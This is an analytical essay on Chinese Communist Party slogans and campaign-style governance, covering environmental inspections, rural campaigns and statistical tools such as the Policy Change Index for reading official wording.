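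Ding defines performative governance as the use of visual, verbal and gestural symbols of good governance for an audience of citizens. She argues that officials resort to it when public scrutiny is high and their capacity to solve the problem is low. The bureau's staff worked hard at monitoring and at appearing responsive to complaints, but this had very little effect on air quality. Her surveys and interviews suggest that it still improved the public's opinion of the bureau.

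Formalism, by contrast, is mainly meant for superiors. This affects what we can infer about officials from a lack of results. Officials who produce reports to please the level above may not care about the problem, whereas Ding's officials cared about complaints but lacked the power to act on their causes. Ding spent several months inside the bureau before she realized how little the monitoring achieved. A researcher who had only the bureau's documents would have seen a lot of activity and might well have counted it as enforcement.

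### The Party's drives against empty talk

Party leaders have complained about this kind of language for decades. In 1942 Mao's movement at Yan'an, the Party's wartime base, called for a reform of writing style. After the Cultural Revolution, reformers attacked language that was "fake, exaggerated and empty". In 2001 a plenum passed a decision on improving the Party's working style, and the Central Propaganda Department responded with proposals to oppose formalism and make reports on meetings less rigid. The *People's Daily* admitted at the time that there had been no breakthrough in such reporting for many years.

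Xi began another drive against slogans soon after he took power in late 2012. That December, the *People's Daily* reported that the annual economic conference had no flowers and fewer officials on the dais. Bao Kexin, who ran the state grain reserves corporation, told the paper that everyone already abhorred false, exaggerated and empty things. Bandurski remarked in the China Media Project's account that officials were jumping on Xi's "anti-bandwagon bandwagon". They had recognized the drive as a new priority and were endorsing it in the usual way.

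By the eve of the 2017 congress, Bandurski thought the demand for plain speech had failed. The leadership had told officials to speak plainly but had also forbidden "improper discussion" of central policy, and anti-corruption investigators were looking into officials of every rank. An official who puts policy in his own words may get it wrong or seem to be criticizing it, so repeating the approved wording is safer, even when it is dull. The leadership could easily cut the flowers and speeches at a conference, but to get candid language it would have had to give up some of the control that fixed wording provides.

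### What an echo is evidence of

Officials repeat the approved phrase whether they believe in the policy or doubt it, so the phrase is weak evidence of what they think. Repeating it does show that an official received the instruction and thought it wise to comply. Thirty provincial declarations that a problem is serious are not thirty separate judgements, because they all respond to the same instruction.

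The timing of a formulation's repetition can also be misleading. In June 2003, months after Jiang Zemin had given up the Party leadership, Chinese media began a campaign to study his Three Represents, and observers wondered whether he was reasserting himself against Hu. Fewsmith found in *Studying the Three Represents* that the campaign had long been in preparation and was not in itself evidence of a comeback.

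Reading speeches more systematically does not remove the difficulty. *Slogans or Stance?* (2026) tries to separate slogans from substantive content in speeches by senior officers of state-owned enterprises, and it advises against using its scores to rank individual leaders by loyalty. The same caution applies to using them to judge conviction. A specific commitment that goes beyond the centre's wording is more informative than the wording itself, because superiors can later hold the official to it. A warning he gave before the leadership had adopted any phrase for the danger is better evidence still, because he had no official wording to copy.

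## How a formulation becomes a campaign, and what campaigns achieve

A few formulations become campaigns. This happens when the leadership backs them with inspectors, money and the threat of dismissal, as well as meetings and articles, so that officials have to change what they do for a time, not only what they write in their reports. The Party uses campaigns partly because its ordinary administration tends to fail in predictable ways.

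### Why the centre suspends procedure

In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, the Stanford sociologist Xueguang Zhou explains campaigns as a response to the failures of routine administration, in which each office handles its own field by rule and precedent. Zhou argues that this works badly in a country of China's size. Superiors depend on what their subordinates choose to report, a problem Wang also describes. Inspecting everything would cost too much, and no competitor can replace a government bureau that performs badly, so problems pile up. When they become too serious, the leadership suspends procedure and directs every level of government at one goal.

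His main example comes from the historian Philip Kuhn's study of a sorcery scare in 1768. That March, rumours spread in southern China that travelling strangers were stealing people's souls. Local officials investigated, set aside forced confessions and correctly concluded that the incidents were isolated and had no political meaning. If they reported a false alarm to the emperor, they would seem to lack judgement, but if they kept quiet, he might later accuse them of a cover-up.

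The Qianlong emperor took the rumours for a disguised rebellion and the officials' silence for evasion. He issued direct decrees, punished officials severely and demanded the ringleaders. Officials at every level set aside their own judgement and searched for conspirators. By November it was clear that there were none, and the emperor called off the search and punished a few senior officials as scapegoats. He had forced the whole bureaucracy to pay attention, but its reports had become less accurate because the officials who had rightly seen no conspiracy in the spring had stopped saying so.

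Zhou thinks Chinese governments can mobilize so quickly because an official's career depends more on his superiors' opinion of him than on rules. He is less able to cite rules against an unusual demand than an official in a rule-based bureaucracy, so he is cautious until his superiors' wishes are clear, and then eager. Campaigns come with loud propaganda because officials at every level have to realize that the usual priorities no longer apply. A formulation they have all had to study is well suited to conveying that message.

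According to Zhou, the leadership tends to start a campaign when a disaster overwhelms routine, when a crisis exposes a fault in the routine, or when policy changes direction and the existing bureaucracy cannot follow. He applies this to the Great Leap Forward, to Xi's anti-corruption campaign, and even to the movement of the early 1980s that loosened ideological control. The theory covers so much that it is hard to test, because after any campaign an observer can find some routine that had been failing. It also explains why the leadership has this tool better than it predicts when the leadership will use it, since plenty of routines fail for years without a campaign.

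### Perry on managed campaigns

Deng Xiaoping declared in 1978 that the age of campaigns was over and told officials to "rely on the masses, but do not launch campaigns". Many scholars thought the Party had largely obeyed him, except in birth control and in emergencies such as the SARS epidemic of 2003. In her 2011 chapter *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*, the Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry argued that the Party had kept campaigns but changed how it ran them. In what she calls managed campaigns, the bureaucracy carries out most of the work, and the leadership mainly mobilizes grassroots officials rather than ordinary peasants.

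The leaders were uneasy about the word "campaign". Li Peng, then premier, recorded in his diary that someone at a September 1988 meeting on inflation proposed "a campaign without announcing it as a campaign". The mood in the hall turned tense. Li volunteered to take charge, and a few days later he proposed a plan for price inspections that encouraged the public to report offenders.

Perry's main case is "constructing a new socialist countryside". The legislature adopted the phrase as a goal in June 1956. Over the next two decades officials applied it to the Great Leap Forward, to sending urban youth to the villages and even to planting orchards. They used it less in the 1990s, when growth policy favoured the coastal cities, although Party theorists kept it in use by attributing the idea to Deng.

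A plenum revived the phrase in October 2005 as a "great historic mission", and this time the leadership committed resources to it. Between April 2006 and January 2007 every county Party secretary and county head in China, more than 5,300 people, had to attend a week of training on the programme. The Ministry of Agriculture carried out its largest village survey so far. The programme promised free compulsory schooling, new cooperative medical services and more state investment in roads, water and public utilities. The wording was half a century old, so an analyst could have recognized the change only from the training, the survey and the promised investment.

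Officials avoided the word "campaign" (*yundong*) and called the programme an "activity" or an "action". The programme also differed from Mao's campaigns in that its leaders rejected class struggle, expected the work to take many years, and borrowed openly from abroad. In 2005 the State Council sent a delegation to Seoul to study South Korea's rural movement of the 1970s. But local officials still used coercion, and the *Yan'an Daily* warned that some places had "already shown signs of conducting a mass campaign".

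### A campaign from start to finish

The central environmental inspections illustrate most of the stages of a campaign. The immediate trigger was smog. In January 2013, Beijing's worst daily level of fine particles was about 22 times the World Health Organization's guideline. Routine enforcement had been weak for much longer. The central environmental agency had set up six regional supervision centres in 2008, but *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* describes their results as disappointing because the centres lacked authority. Officials' promotion still depended more on economic growth than on clean air.

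Local environmental bureaus had reasons to be lenient with polluters. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023) explain in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* that the city government controlled a bureau's funds and staff and could tell it to go easy on a valuable employer. Many bureaus were also short of funds, and much of the money from pollution fees and fines went back to them, so a bureau could earn more by letting a factory continue to pollute and pay.

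The leadership next needs a slogan and someone to take charge. The new socialist countryside had a twenty-character summary that began with "develop production, enrich livelihood". Many campaigns also have a leading group, a Party body that brings together officials from several ministries under a senior leader, so that no ministry can refuse to cooperate. In July 2015 the Central Leading Group for Comprehensively Deepening Reforms approved the environmental inspection scheme. According to *Effect of government's environmental attention on corporate philanthropy*, earlier policy had concentrated on companies, but the new inspectors would also examine local governments.

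Higher levels then turn the goal into tasks and numbers they can check. In the drive against rural poverty under Xi, officials kept electronic records on every household they were supposed to help and tracked whether it had "doffed the hat of poverty".

Higher authorities often send a work team, a temporary group, to do an urgent task that they think the local bureaucracy cannot or will not do. Perry (2021), in *Missionaries of the Party*, traces the practice to Soviet shock brigades, although Chinese teams drew more on villagers and intellectuals. In the early 1960s, more than 3.5 million people served on teams that investigated village officials for corruption. During the new socialist countryside programme, the city of Xuzhou, in Jiangsu, sent out 3,078 teams with 6,763 members, or about two people per team. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, one province posted officials from its own departments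 to every township in the areas around the capital to keep order, and a county there sent its staff into every village, as Zhou found during his fieldwork. Those officials were away from their normal jobs for months, and the lost work may never appear in a budget.

Inspection and punishment follow. The first round of environmental inspections started with a pilot in Hebei in early 2016 and had covered all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China by September 2017. A team stayed about a month in each province, visited cities and counties without warning, and took complaints directly from the public. It then published its findings, and the province had to submit a plan to correct the faults. Shen and colleagues cite these official totals for the round:

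| Measure | Total, 2016–17 |
|---|---|
| Complaints from citizens | about 135,000 |
| Companies punished | about 29,000 |
| Fines | about 1.43 billion yuan (US$224 million) |
| People detained | 1,527 |
| Officials held accountable | 18,199 |
| Of these, leading officials at county level or above | 875 |

The fines averaged about 49,000 yuan per company punished, which is little for a large factory. Orders to close or install new equipment, and the risk to officials' careers, were probably more frightening. Still, fewer than one in twenty of the officials held accountable were leading officials at county level or above, so most of those disciplined were junior.

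A campaign may end with the leadership declaring victory. By early 2021 Xi was claiming to have eliminated extreme poverty. The sociologist Thomas Gold called this claim a boast in *Kristen E. Looney's Mobilizing for Development* (Teets, Gold and colleagues, 2021), a roundtable on a book about rural campaigns. Other campaigns fade without an announcement. *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* (Feng, 2019), a review of the Chinese debate, describes one way this happens. Higher authorities begin to criticize local officials for enforcing the campaign too bluntly, and officials lower down understand that the pressure is easing.

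The leadership can also make the campaign itself routine. After the first round of environmental inspections, it announced that inspections would continue regularly and carried out a second round between 2019 and 2022.

### Whether pollution returned when the inspectors left

Karplus and Wu (2020) found in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* that sulphur dioxide concentrations at coal-fired power plants in the targeted cities fell by 25 to 27 per cent on average during the month of an inspection. They rose again once the scrutiny ended. Karplus and Wu concluded that the inspections made the central government's effort visible but brought no lasting environmental improvement.

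The published version of the study, Karplus and Wu's *Dynamic responses of SO2 pollution to China’s environmental inspections* (2023), uses a staggered difference-in-differences design. Inspectors reached different cities at different times, so researchers can compare the change in a city under inspection with the change over the same period in cities not under inspection. A mild winter or a fall in electricity demand would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. The comparison is therefore fairly convincing evidence that the inspectors caused the drop in pollution during inspections.

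In the 2020 version, pollution returned sooner at state-owned plants that answered to the central government than at plants that answered to the city. This is surprising if a campaign works by passing the centre's orders down. It may be because the inspectors mainly threatened local officials, who had little power over the managers of centrally owned plants.

Other studies disagree about which pollutants fell. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* uses regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden change at the date an inspection began. It finds reductions in coarse and fine particles and carbon monoxide, but no significant change in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or ozone. The central government concentrated its assessments on the pollutants that fell, so local officials may have focused their efforts on those. The result for sulphur dioxide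 does not necessarily contradict Karplus and Wu, because power plants are only one source of the gas in a city's air. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* is more favourable and finds that some gains from the first round outlasted the visits, mainly in coarse particles and sulphur dioxide.

Shen and colleagues asked whether the inspections weakened the protection that powerful companies enjoyed. Their example is Laoganma, a chilli sauce maker and major taxpayer in Guiyang. The local government had promised to pay for the company's pollution control and signed a contract limiting the environmental bureau's inspections. The central team arrived in April 2017 and in three days received 19 complaints about greasy fumes from Laoganma's plants. It interviewed the company four times that year, and the province set a deadline. The company reportedly solved the problem by changing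 its technology and moving a factory.

To find out whether this was typical, they matched data from monitors on factory chimneys with government records on companies in six polluting industries, which gave them 16,870 yearly observations between 2014 and 2018. They measured a company's bargaining power by its share of its city's industrial output. Two cement works of the same size in one province might account for 20 per cent and 1 per cent of their respective cities' output. If both face the same enforcement, they should break the emission standards about equally often.

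Before the inspections, the more important companies committed more violations. In the 2023 working paper, this relationship disappeared afterwards, even between inspections. The published article, Shen, Wang and Zhang's *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (2025), reports only that the gaps "narrowed significantly", which is a safer conclusion because a relationship can lose statistical significance without falling to zero. By late 2017 the inspectors had visited every province, leaving no uninspected province for comparison, and other policies of those years may have caused some of the change.

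The findings of Karplus and Wu and of Shen and colleagues can both be true. Shen and colleagues found a narrower gap between how often important companies and others broke the rules, whereas Karplus and Wu measured the level of a single pollutant. A power plant could return to its old emissions after an inspection and still be within the legal limit. Shen and colleagues' explanation also depends on companies expecting the inspectors to return, so if it is correct, the benefit should fade once that expectation does.

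### What is known about poverty alleviation

Researchers know much less about the effects of the anti-poverty campaign than about those of the environmental inspections. Higher authorities posted teams to poor villages for several years at a time, often led by a "first secretary" from a university or another employer, and sent mobile inspection teams to check on progress. In one Hubei county that Perry describes, village meetings chose which households would receive help, and the county used computer analysis to decide where to send inspectors unannounced.

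These arrangements produced detailed records, but they are weak evidence of the campaign's effect. A household leaves the register when officials certify that it is no longer poor. It might have escaped poverty anyway as the economy grew, and it might become poor again after the team leaves. A fair test would compare similar households inside and outside the programme and follow them for years. Perry cites a study predicting that villages will return to their earlier condition as soon as the teams withdraw, and she says it is unclear how much the teams contributed to reducing poverty.

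Perry thinks the teams' effect on their own members is clearer. Researchers interviewed dozens of young university staff serving as first secretaries in Yunnan and Guizhou in 2019. Most complained about separation from their families but seemed sincerely committed to the work. One, without prompting, compared himself to a Christian missionary. Perry argues that this kind of service has helped the Party keep the loyalty of educated people, whose disaffection weakened communist governments in Europe. The interviews fit her argument, but volunteers may have been more committed to begin with, and people whose careers depend on the Party may not tell an interviewer about their doubts.

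### How campaigns go wrong

Of the ways campaigns fail, excessive compliance follows most directly from how they work. The Qianlong emperor complained that when he was strict in one or two cases, his officials would "all scurry to be strict". In Wen county in Henan, leaders who wanted to beautify villages for the new socialist countryside ordered public officials, teachers and medical staff to return to their home villages and pull up crops in front of houses and along roads. Poor villagers who said they lived on those crops were told they could lose their welfare payments.

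Officials overshoot because they risk more by doing too little than by doing too much. Suppose 20 of a county's 100 workshops pollute and an inspection team is due in a week. Testing every workshop would take a month. If the county head misses a polluter, he may lose his post, but if he closes a clean workshop, only its owner and workers suffer. His safest choice is therefore to close all 100, even though that is bad for the county.

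Chinese critics call this "cutting with a single knife" (*yidaoqie*), meaning that officials apply one rule everywhere regardless of conditions. The central authorities condemn it too, but local officials can fairly object that when they close polluting sites as instructed, the public blames them rather than the campaign, as Feng's review describes. Telling officials to use more judgement will achieve little while they can still lose their jobs for being too lenient.

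Pressure for results also encourages false figures. During the new socialist countryside programme, critics accused officials in poor areas of "blindly making false reports". Other officials chose prosperous villages as models because these would make better success stories. The leadership starts a campaign partly because it distrusts routine reports, and then often judges the campaign by reports from officials who have even more reason to exaggerate. Unannounced visits, direct complaints from citizens and automatic monitors reduce this problem, which is one reason the evidence is better on pollution than on villages.

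Finally, campaigns wear officials out. Members of anti-poverty teams usually could not go home even for major holidays, and they worried that their employers would forget them at promotion time. Some local governments used surveillance cameras and facial recognition to catch members who slipped away. Local cadres complained that the teams expected too much and arrived unpredictably. Zero-COVID, the best-known recent campaign, put similar demands on grassroots staff nationwide.

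### Looney's comparison of China, Taiwan and South Korea

These failures do not prove that campaigns never work. In *Mobilizing for Development* (2020), the political scientist Kristen Looney defines a campaign as a policy that needs high levels of mobilization to achieve dramatic change. She compares rural campaigns in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s with China's "new socialist countryside" campaign, and ranks Taiwan's results highest and China's lowest.

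Looney argues that rural campaigns are more likely to succeed when the government wants to develop the countryside rather than extract resources from it, the centre can control local officials, and farmers take part as partners. The last condition depends on farmers' organizations that are connected to the state, so that their complaints reach someone with power, and independent enough to make complaints at all. Taiwan's farmers' associations were both. South Korea's cooperative federation was well connected but not independent, and China's organizations were neither.

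Looney's fieldwork in Ganzhou, a prefecture in Jiangxi, shows how extensively officials can mobilize villages without real participation. The authorities organized 39,000 officials into work teams, and more than 24,000 villages formed "peasant councils" of five to fifteen members. The councils got villagers to contribute cash and labour. But Looney judges that local participation was hollow, and officials remade many villagers' homes and communities without asking them. The central government had also sent mixed signals about whether the goal was better villages, faster urbanization or more consumer spending. Local officials used the uncertainty to demolish and rebuild whole villages and to seize land.

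In the roundtable, the reviewers generally praised the book but questioned parts of its comparison. Jessica Teets wanted a clear case in which farmers' organizations had stopped a campaign from going too far. Looney conceded that her sources did not show one, and said she was developing a hypothesis rather than strictly testing causes. Lynette Ong asked whether earlier land reform had made the later campaigns possible. Gold doubted that China belonged in the comparison, given its size and violent history. Looney replied that she had matched periods in which each economy was starting to grow rapidly and its government had begun to support farmers instead of taking resources from them.

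Julia Strauss offered a different explanation, that Taiwan may have done well because its officials divided the campaign into easily measured jobs, such as laying roads and bringing electricity to remote villages. South Korea's campaign did better at replacing thatched roofs than at persuading farmers to plant a new kind of rice that nobody liked. Her explanation is compatible with Looney's and also fits the Chinese evidence. A campaign can get a road built or a factory closed, because an inspector can see the result and it stays in place for a while. Campaigns are less suited to keeping emissions low, which takes daily effort long after the inspector has left.

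Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, since Taiwan differed from China in many ways. But the comparison suggests that central pressure is not enough, and that the people affected must also be able to tell the centre when its officials are doing harm. The Chinese authorities are wary of independent organizations that could do this.

### Do campaigns repair weak institutions or keep them weak?

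Zhou calls campaigns a "repair mechanism". For example, cities had protected important companies for years despite national environmental standards, and the environmental inspectors broke up at least some of these arrangements. Feng's review adds that local authorities can put companies with a good record on a "positive list" and exempt them from the next crackdown, so the threat of a campaign gives companies a reason to accept stricter rules. Perry's 2011 chapter suggests that campaigns helped the Chinese party-state avoid the bureaucratic rigidity that many scholars blame for the Soviet collapse.

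Many scholars outside China see campaigns as a move away from the authority of law. Officials who expect the next campaign to override today's rules have little reason to build their work around those rules. Campaigns may also damage the skills and records that routine administration depends on. The political scientist Michel Oksenberg found that the mass irrigation campaign of 1957–58 weakened official reporting and lowered respect for technical expertise. He concluded that, on balance, it held back the development of China's water resources.

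The disagreement depends partly on what the leadership does between campaigns. In September 2016, during the first round of inspections, the central authorities issued guidelines that made provincial environmental bureaus the main managers of the city bureaus, including their budgets. This addressed a cause of weak enforcement, because a mayor would find it harder to order a bureau to protect a local employer. A campaign therefore does not necessarily prevent reform. An equivalent change is harder to see in the anti-poverty campaign, and Perry herself says that strengthening local administration would serve many goals better than sending work teams.

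A campaign inspectorate looks much like an ordinary institution when it visits every province every few years, follows a consistent protocol and publishes its findings. Shen and colleagues call such regularized campaigns a new form of institution. But Zhou warns that recurring campaigns lose some of their force as officials adapt to them. On present evidence, campaigns can compensate for weak local enforcement for a time, but the improvement lasts only if the leadership keeps up the pressure or changes the incentives that caused the weakness.

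### How to tell a campaign from a slogan

Five signs help to tell whether the leadership has begun a campaign or only adopted a phrase.

| Sign | What to look for | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading group | A named body under a senior leader, with power over several ministries | Someone is responsible, and ministries find it harder to refuse |
| Targets | Numbers and deadlines that affect officials' evaluations | Superiors can tell who has failed |
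| Inspectors | Teams from a higher level with their own sources of information | The centre relies less on reports from the people it is checking |
| Sanctions | Officials disciplined, or companies fined or closed, over this issue | Ignoring the phrase has a cost |
| Budget line | New money, or staff moved from other work | The leadership has given up something else |

The signs differ in strength. A leading group is easy to create and may rarely meet, and officials can falsify their progress towards a target. Punishments and spending are stronger evidence because they impose a loss on someone. Reassigned staff count as spending, since campaigns often borrow staff instead of hiring.

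The environmental inspections show nearly all the signs of a campaign, while the new socialist countryside is a less clear case. It had training, work teams and public investment, but there is less evidence of punishment, and Teets argues that it was an ordinary policy initiative. Looney counts it as a campaign because local officials understood it as one and acted accordingly, though the label matters less than which signs were present.

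The checklist can also mislead in two ways. The leadership can act on a phrase through ordinary laws and standards without a campaign, so the absence of these signs does not mean it has done nothing. The signs can also be present for only one of the goals in a phrase. Under a formulation such as the "integrated approach to development and security", a government might provide money and set targets for development but not for security.

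## Measuring whether official wording predicts policy

Some Party phrases have appeared shortly before large policy changes, and officials have repeated others for years while little changed. Examples of both are easy to find, so an outsider cannot judge from examples alone how reliably official wording predicts policy.

To test whether official wording predicts policy, an analyst needs the date on which a phrase appeared and the later date on which policy changed. The analyst should decide beforehand what change to look for, because almost any later event can look like a success to someone searching for one. The change should also be something other people can check, such as a new rule or a line in a budget. The analyst also needs the base rate, which is how often policy in a field changes regardless of what officials say. Cases in which officials repeated a phrase and nothing followed are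 the hardest to collect, because historians write about slogans that opened campaigns but few people keep a record of the rest.

### Repetition and novelty in an invented example

In an invented example, an analyst follows 100 policy fields, and policy changes in 20 of them. Officials repeat an old slogan in 70 per cent of the fields where policy changes and 40 per cent of the others. New wording appears in 50 per cent of the fields where policy changes and 10 per cent of the others.

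| Sign (invented figures) | Fields that changed (20) | Fields that did not (80) | Chance of change when the sign is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old slogan repeated | 14 | 32 | 14 in 46, about 30% |
| New wording | 10 | 8 | 10 in 18, about 56% |

Before reading anything, the analyst would put the chance of change in any field at 20 per cent. The slogan raises that estimate only to about 30 per cent, because it is also common in fields that don't change. New wording raises it to about 56 per cent. An analyst who studied only the 20 fields that changed would wrongly conclude that the slogan was the better predictor, because it appeared in 14 of them and new wording appeared in 10.

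A sign is more useful the more often it appears where policy changes compared with where it does not. The slogan appears in 70 per cent of fields where policy changed and 40 per cent of those where it did not, a ratio of 1.75. For new wording, the figures are 50 and 10 per cent, a ratio of 5, but it still misses half the changes in this example. If policy changed in only 5 fields out of 100 and these percentages stayed the same, new wording would raise the chance of change from 5 to about 21 per cent, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

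The real percentages are unknown, but there are reasons to expect a similar pattern. Officials repeat old phrases whether or not anyone plans to act on them, but most leaders wouldn't go to the trouble of getting new central wording approved unless they wanted something to change. For the same reason, Qian Gang's counts are probably most useful to an analyst when a term enters a congress report or drops out of it.

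A change from the usual pattern can also mislead. In 2025 Xi seemed to appear less often in the state media, and some observers concluded that he was losing power. According to Lingua Sinica's *China politics* page, its writers argued in July of that year that the change was overstated and that it was too early to tell. Such a change is a reason to look more closely, but the analyst still has to find out what caused it.

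### How the Policy Change Index works

Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, tried to detect departures of this kind automatically. The April 2019 version of their Policy Change Index for China covers 1951 to early 2019. It tracks which articles the *People's Daily* puts on its front page, rather than counting phrases, because they assume editors put the leadership's priorities there. This fits Wang's view that placement matters more than repetition.

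Chan and Zhong collected 1,910,989 articles published between May 1946 and March 2019, of which 11.8 per cent appeared on the front page. To calculate the index for any quarter, they train a neural network on articles from the previous five years to identify from the text which ones ran on the front page. The network also receives a few facts about each article, such as its length, whether it came out at a weekend and how many articles the newspaper ran that day.

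They keep a fifth of the articles from those five years out of the training, and use them to measure how well the network does on articles it has not seen. Then they test it on the new quarter. If the editors' priorities have stayed the same, it should do about equally well on both sets. The index is the size of the difference:

Policy Change Index = | F1 on the held-back articles − F1 on the new quarter |

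F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of the network's picks that were on the front page with the share of front-page articles that it picked. Simple accuracy would be useless here, because a network that never picked anything would be correct for about 88 per cent of articles. Suppose the held-back set contains 100 front-page articles and the network picks 100 articles, of which 75 are correct, giving an F1 of 0.75. If it then gets only 50 out of 100 right in the new quarter, its F1 falls to 0.50 and the index is 0.25.

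A fall in the score is easy to interpret. If the newspaper had kept articles on poverty on its inside pages for five years and then began printing them on the front page, the network would miss many of them, and the missed articles would show what had become more important.

But the formula uses an absolute value, so a large improvement also counts, and one occurred in 1993. Between 1988 and 1992, reformers and conservatives in the leadership disagreed about the economy, so an article in favour of markets might reach the front page one day and not the next, and the network could not learn a clear rule. Its score jumped in the first quarter of 1993 because the paper had begun to put such articles on the front page more consistently.

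To find out what the new priority was, Chan and Zhong sampled 150 articles from the earlier period that the network had predicted would be on the front page, 75 wrongly and 75 correctly. They sorted the articles by subject and compared the error rates with those of the new quarter. The errors fell most heavily on reform of state enterprises, private business and the building of markets. Chan and Zhong present the index as less subjective than methods in which researchers classify topics. This is true of detecting a spike, but interpreting one is as subjective as those methods, because Chan and Zhong classified the sampled articles using their own judgement.

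### What the index caught and missed

Chan and Zhong compared the index with a list of turning points on which historians of the Chinese economy largely agree.

| Policy change | What the index did | Their explanation of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward, 1958 | Rose months before | |
| Cultural Revolution, 1966 | Gave no advance signal | Mao prepared it in secret |
| Economic reform, 1978 | Rose months before | |
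| Crackdown and pause in reform, 1989 | Did not register it | The subject was too sensitive to publicize |
| Faster market reform, 1993 | Rose months before | |
| Slower reform and more social spending, 2004–05 | Rose in early 2004 | |
| Stimulus of four trillion yuan, 2008 | Gave no advance signal | It answered an unforeseen financial crisis |

The explanations are reasonable. On the day the protests were suppressed in June 1989, the *People's Daily* printed only one article about it, barely more than a hundred characters long, so the network had almost nothing to learn from. But the explanations also mean that the index can give advance warning only of changes that the leadership has planned and is willing to publicize. A foreign government or investor may care more about changes that are unplanned or kept quiet.

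The dates of the successes are less firm than the table suggests. Chan and Zhong date the slowdown in reform to 2004 in one passage and 2005 in another, and the slogan they link to it, "Socialist Harmonious Society", was launched in October 2005, well over a year after the spike. The index rose in early 1993, before the broad programme of market reform that November, but the Party had already adopted the "socialist market economy" as its goal at its congress in October 1992. For 1993, at least, the index predicted that the leadership would carry out a policy it had already announced in the congress report.

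Chan and Zhong say that the index has made no major false alarms. This is hard to check without a rule for how large a rise counts as an alarm and how soon a change must follow. The index covers 273 quarters, and the table lists seven changes. If the index gave a false alarm in only one in twenty of the quarters without a change, it would have given about 13 false alarms and four correct ones. A vague interpretation also makes it easier to count an alarm as correct. Chan and Zhong linked a rise in early 2013 to two conflicting initiatives under Xi, one reviving Maoist ideology and the other promoting markets, and many later policies would have fitted one or the other.

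The historical test also used information from the future. The network turns words into numbers using a word embedding, a table that gives words with similar meanings similar values. Other researchers had built the table from *People's Daily* articles published from 1946 to 2017, so even the network for 1958 drew on later uses of each word. Chan and Zhong acknowledge this in a footnote and say that a table built only from earlier articles would have been lower quality. The effect may be small, but no one could have made the early successful forecasts at the time.

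Predictions made since then are a fairer test. In early 2019 the United States was using tariffs to press China to shrink its state sector and protect intellectual property. The index had just risen, and the unexpected front-page articles favoured industrial policy and state support. Chan and Zhong concluded that major concessions were unlikely. The talks soon broke down, and the Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* counts the prediction as a success over commentators who had expected a deal. But in January 2020 the two governments signed a first trade agreement that included Chinese promises on intellectual property. Whether the prediction was right depends on the cutoff date and on what counts as a major concession.

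The Mercatus Center also cites 2020, when the index detected an unusual emphasis on military power in the *People's Daily*. A few months later China sent fighter jets across the median line of the Taiwan Strait and clashed with Indian troops. The warning was useful, but it did not indicate where or when China would act. Zhong worked at the Mercatus Center, which helps explain why its summary describes only successes.

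The index continued after the paper, and in the second quarter of 2024 it was close to its all-time low and showed no sign of a major change, according to the Policy Change Index's *All the Chinese President’s Men*, a newsletter that Chan and Zhong edit. The code is public, but its entry in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, *Policy Change Index for China (PCI-China)*, lists no active maintainers. Chan and Zhong cannot release the newspaper articles, which makes the results harder to check. An independent test still looks feasible, since other researchers have worked with a separate collection of about two million *People's Daily* articles.

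### Clear and ambiguous instructions

Even a correct alarm does not predict what local officials will do. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang distinguishes between clear instructions, which tell officials what they may or may not do, and ambiguous ones, which let them adapt the policy to local conditions. "Banks must not lend to unlicensed developers" would be clear, but under "Promote the healthy development of property lending," one city could tighten lending while another expanded it, and both could claim to have complied.

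Whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous affects what counts as a failed prediction. An analyst can check whether officials obeyed a clear instruction. But provinces may respond to an ambiguous one in such different ways that a national average might show no change, even though many officials acted. If a phrase produces no uniform result, it may have been empty, or the leadership may have been waiting to see what local governments would try.

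Ang and her colleagues have since built a large collection of official documents, the Chinese Adaptive Policy Corpus, to study such instructions systematically. The published part, CAPC-CG, contains central Party and government directives from 1949 to 2023. A separate collection, which is still growing, adds documents from ministries and every level of government down to the county, with 4,997,123 documents in its core. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) report these figures in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, where they used the corpus to study whether a computer can identify how a new directive affects an old one.

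### Recognizing a change in the text

A forecast needs a dated outcome, but the wording of a directive can obscure a change in policy. China introduced its zero-COVID controls in 2020 as epidemic control. When it lifted them in December 2022, it described the move in terms of economic growth and social stability, not as a reversal of health policy. A search for similar wording would probably miss the connection between the 2020 and 2022 documents.

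Chang and colleagues therefore ask whether the two directives in each pair govern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one. They assembled 1,000 pairs, which expert annotators labelled.

| Label | What the later directive does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Continues the policy without material change | 255 |
| Expansion | Broadens its coverage, resources, duties or strictness | 171 |
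| Restriction | Narrows its coverage, or relaxes duties or strictness | 176 |
| Reversal | Cancels or materially reverses it | 127 |
| Irrelevant | Governs a different policy | 271 |

People find this difficult. Two experts who independently labelled 119 of the pairs chose the same label for 75.6 per cent of them. Chang and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.527, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reversals were the easiest to recognize because they usually cancel an earlier document by number. When both experts thought that a directive had continued, broadened or narrowed a policy, they agreed on which of the three in only 7 of 20 cases.

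Language models did worse without special training. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.26 and 0.28 on the same measure, and the best of the others, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.34. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.524 after Chang and colleagues trained it on the experts' labels, and 0.548 when they trained it to answer the two questions separately. Giving it the corpus's codes for the policy obligation in each paragraph did not help, which suggests that what a text requires of officials is a poor guide to whether it tightens or loosens an earlier policy.

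Chang and colleagues say that the trained model reaches the human ceiling, but the two scores measure different things. The human score is the agreement between two experts who used a strict definition of "the same policy". The model's score is its agreement with older labels, whose annotators were told to call a pair irrelevant only if the subjects were clearly different. Each expert agreed with the older labels on that question only 43 to 45 per cent of the time, so the model has learned a rule that the experts would often reject. Chang and colleagues report this problem. They also reviewed 158 doubtful pairs and changed 60 labels, and the retrained model scored about the same, which is somewhat reassuring.

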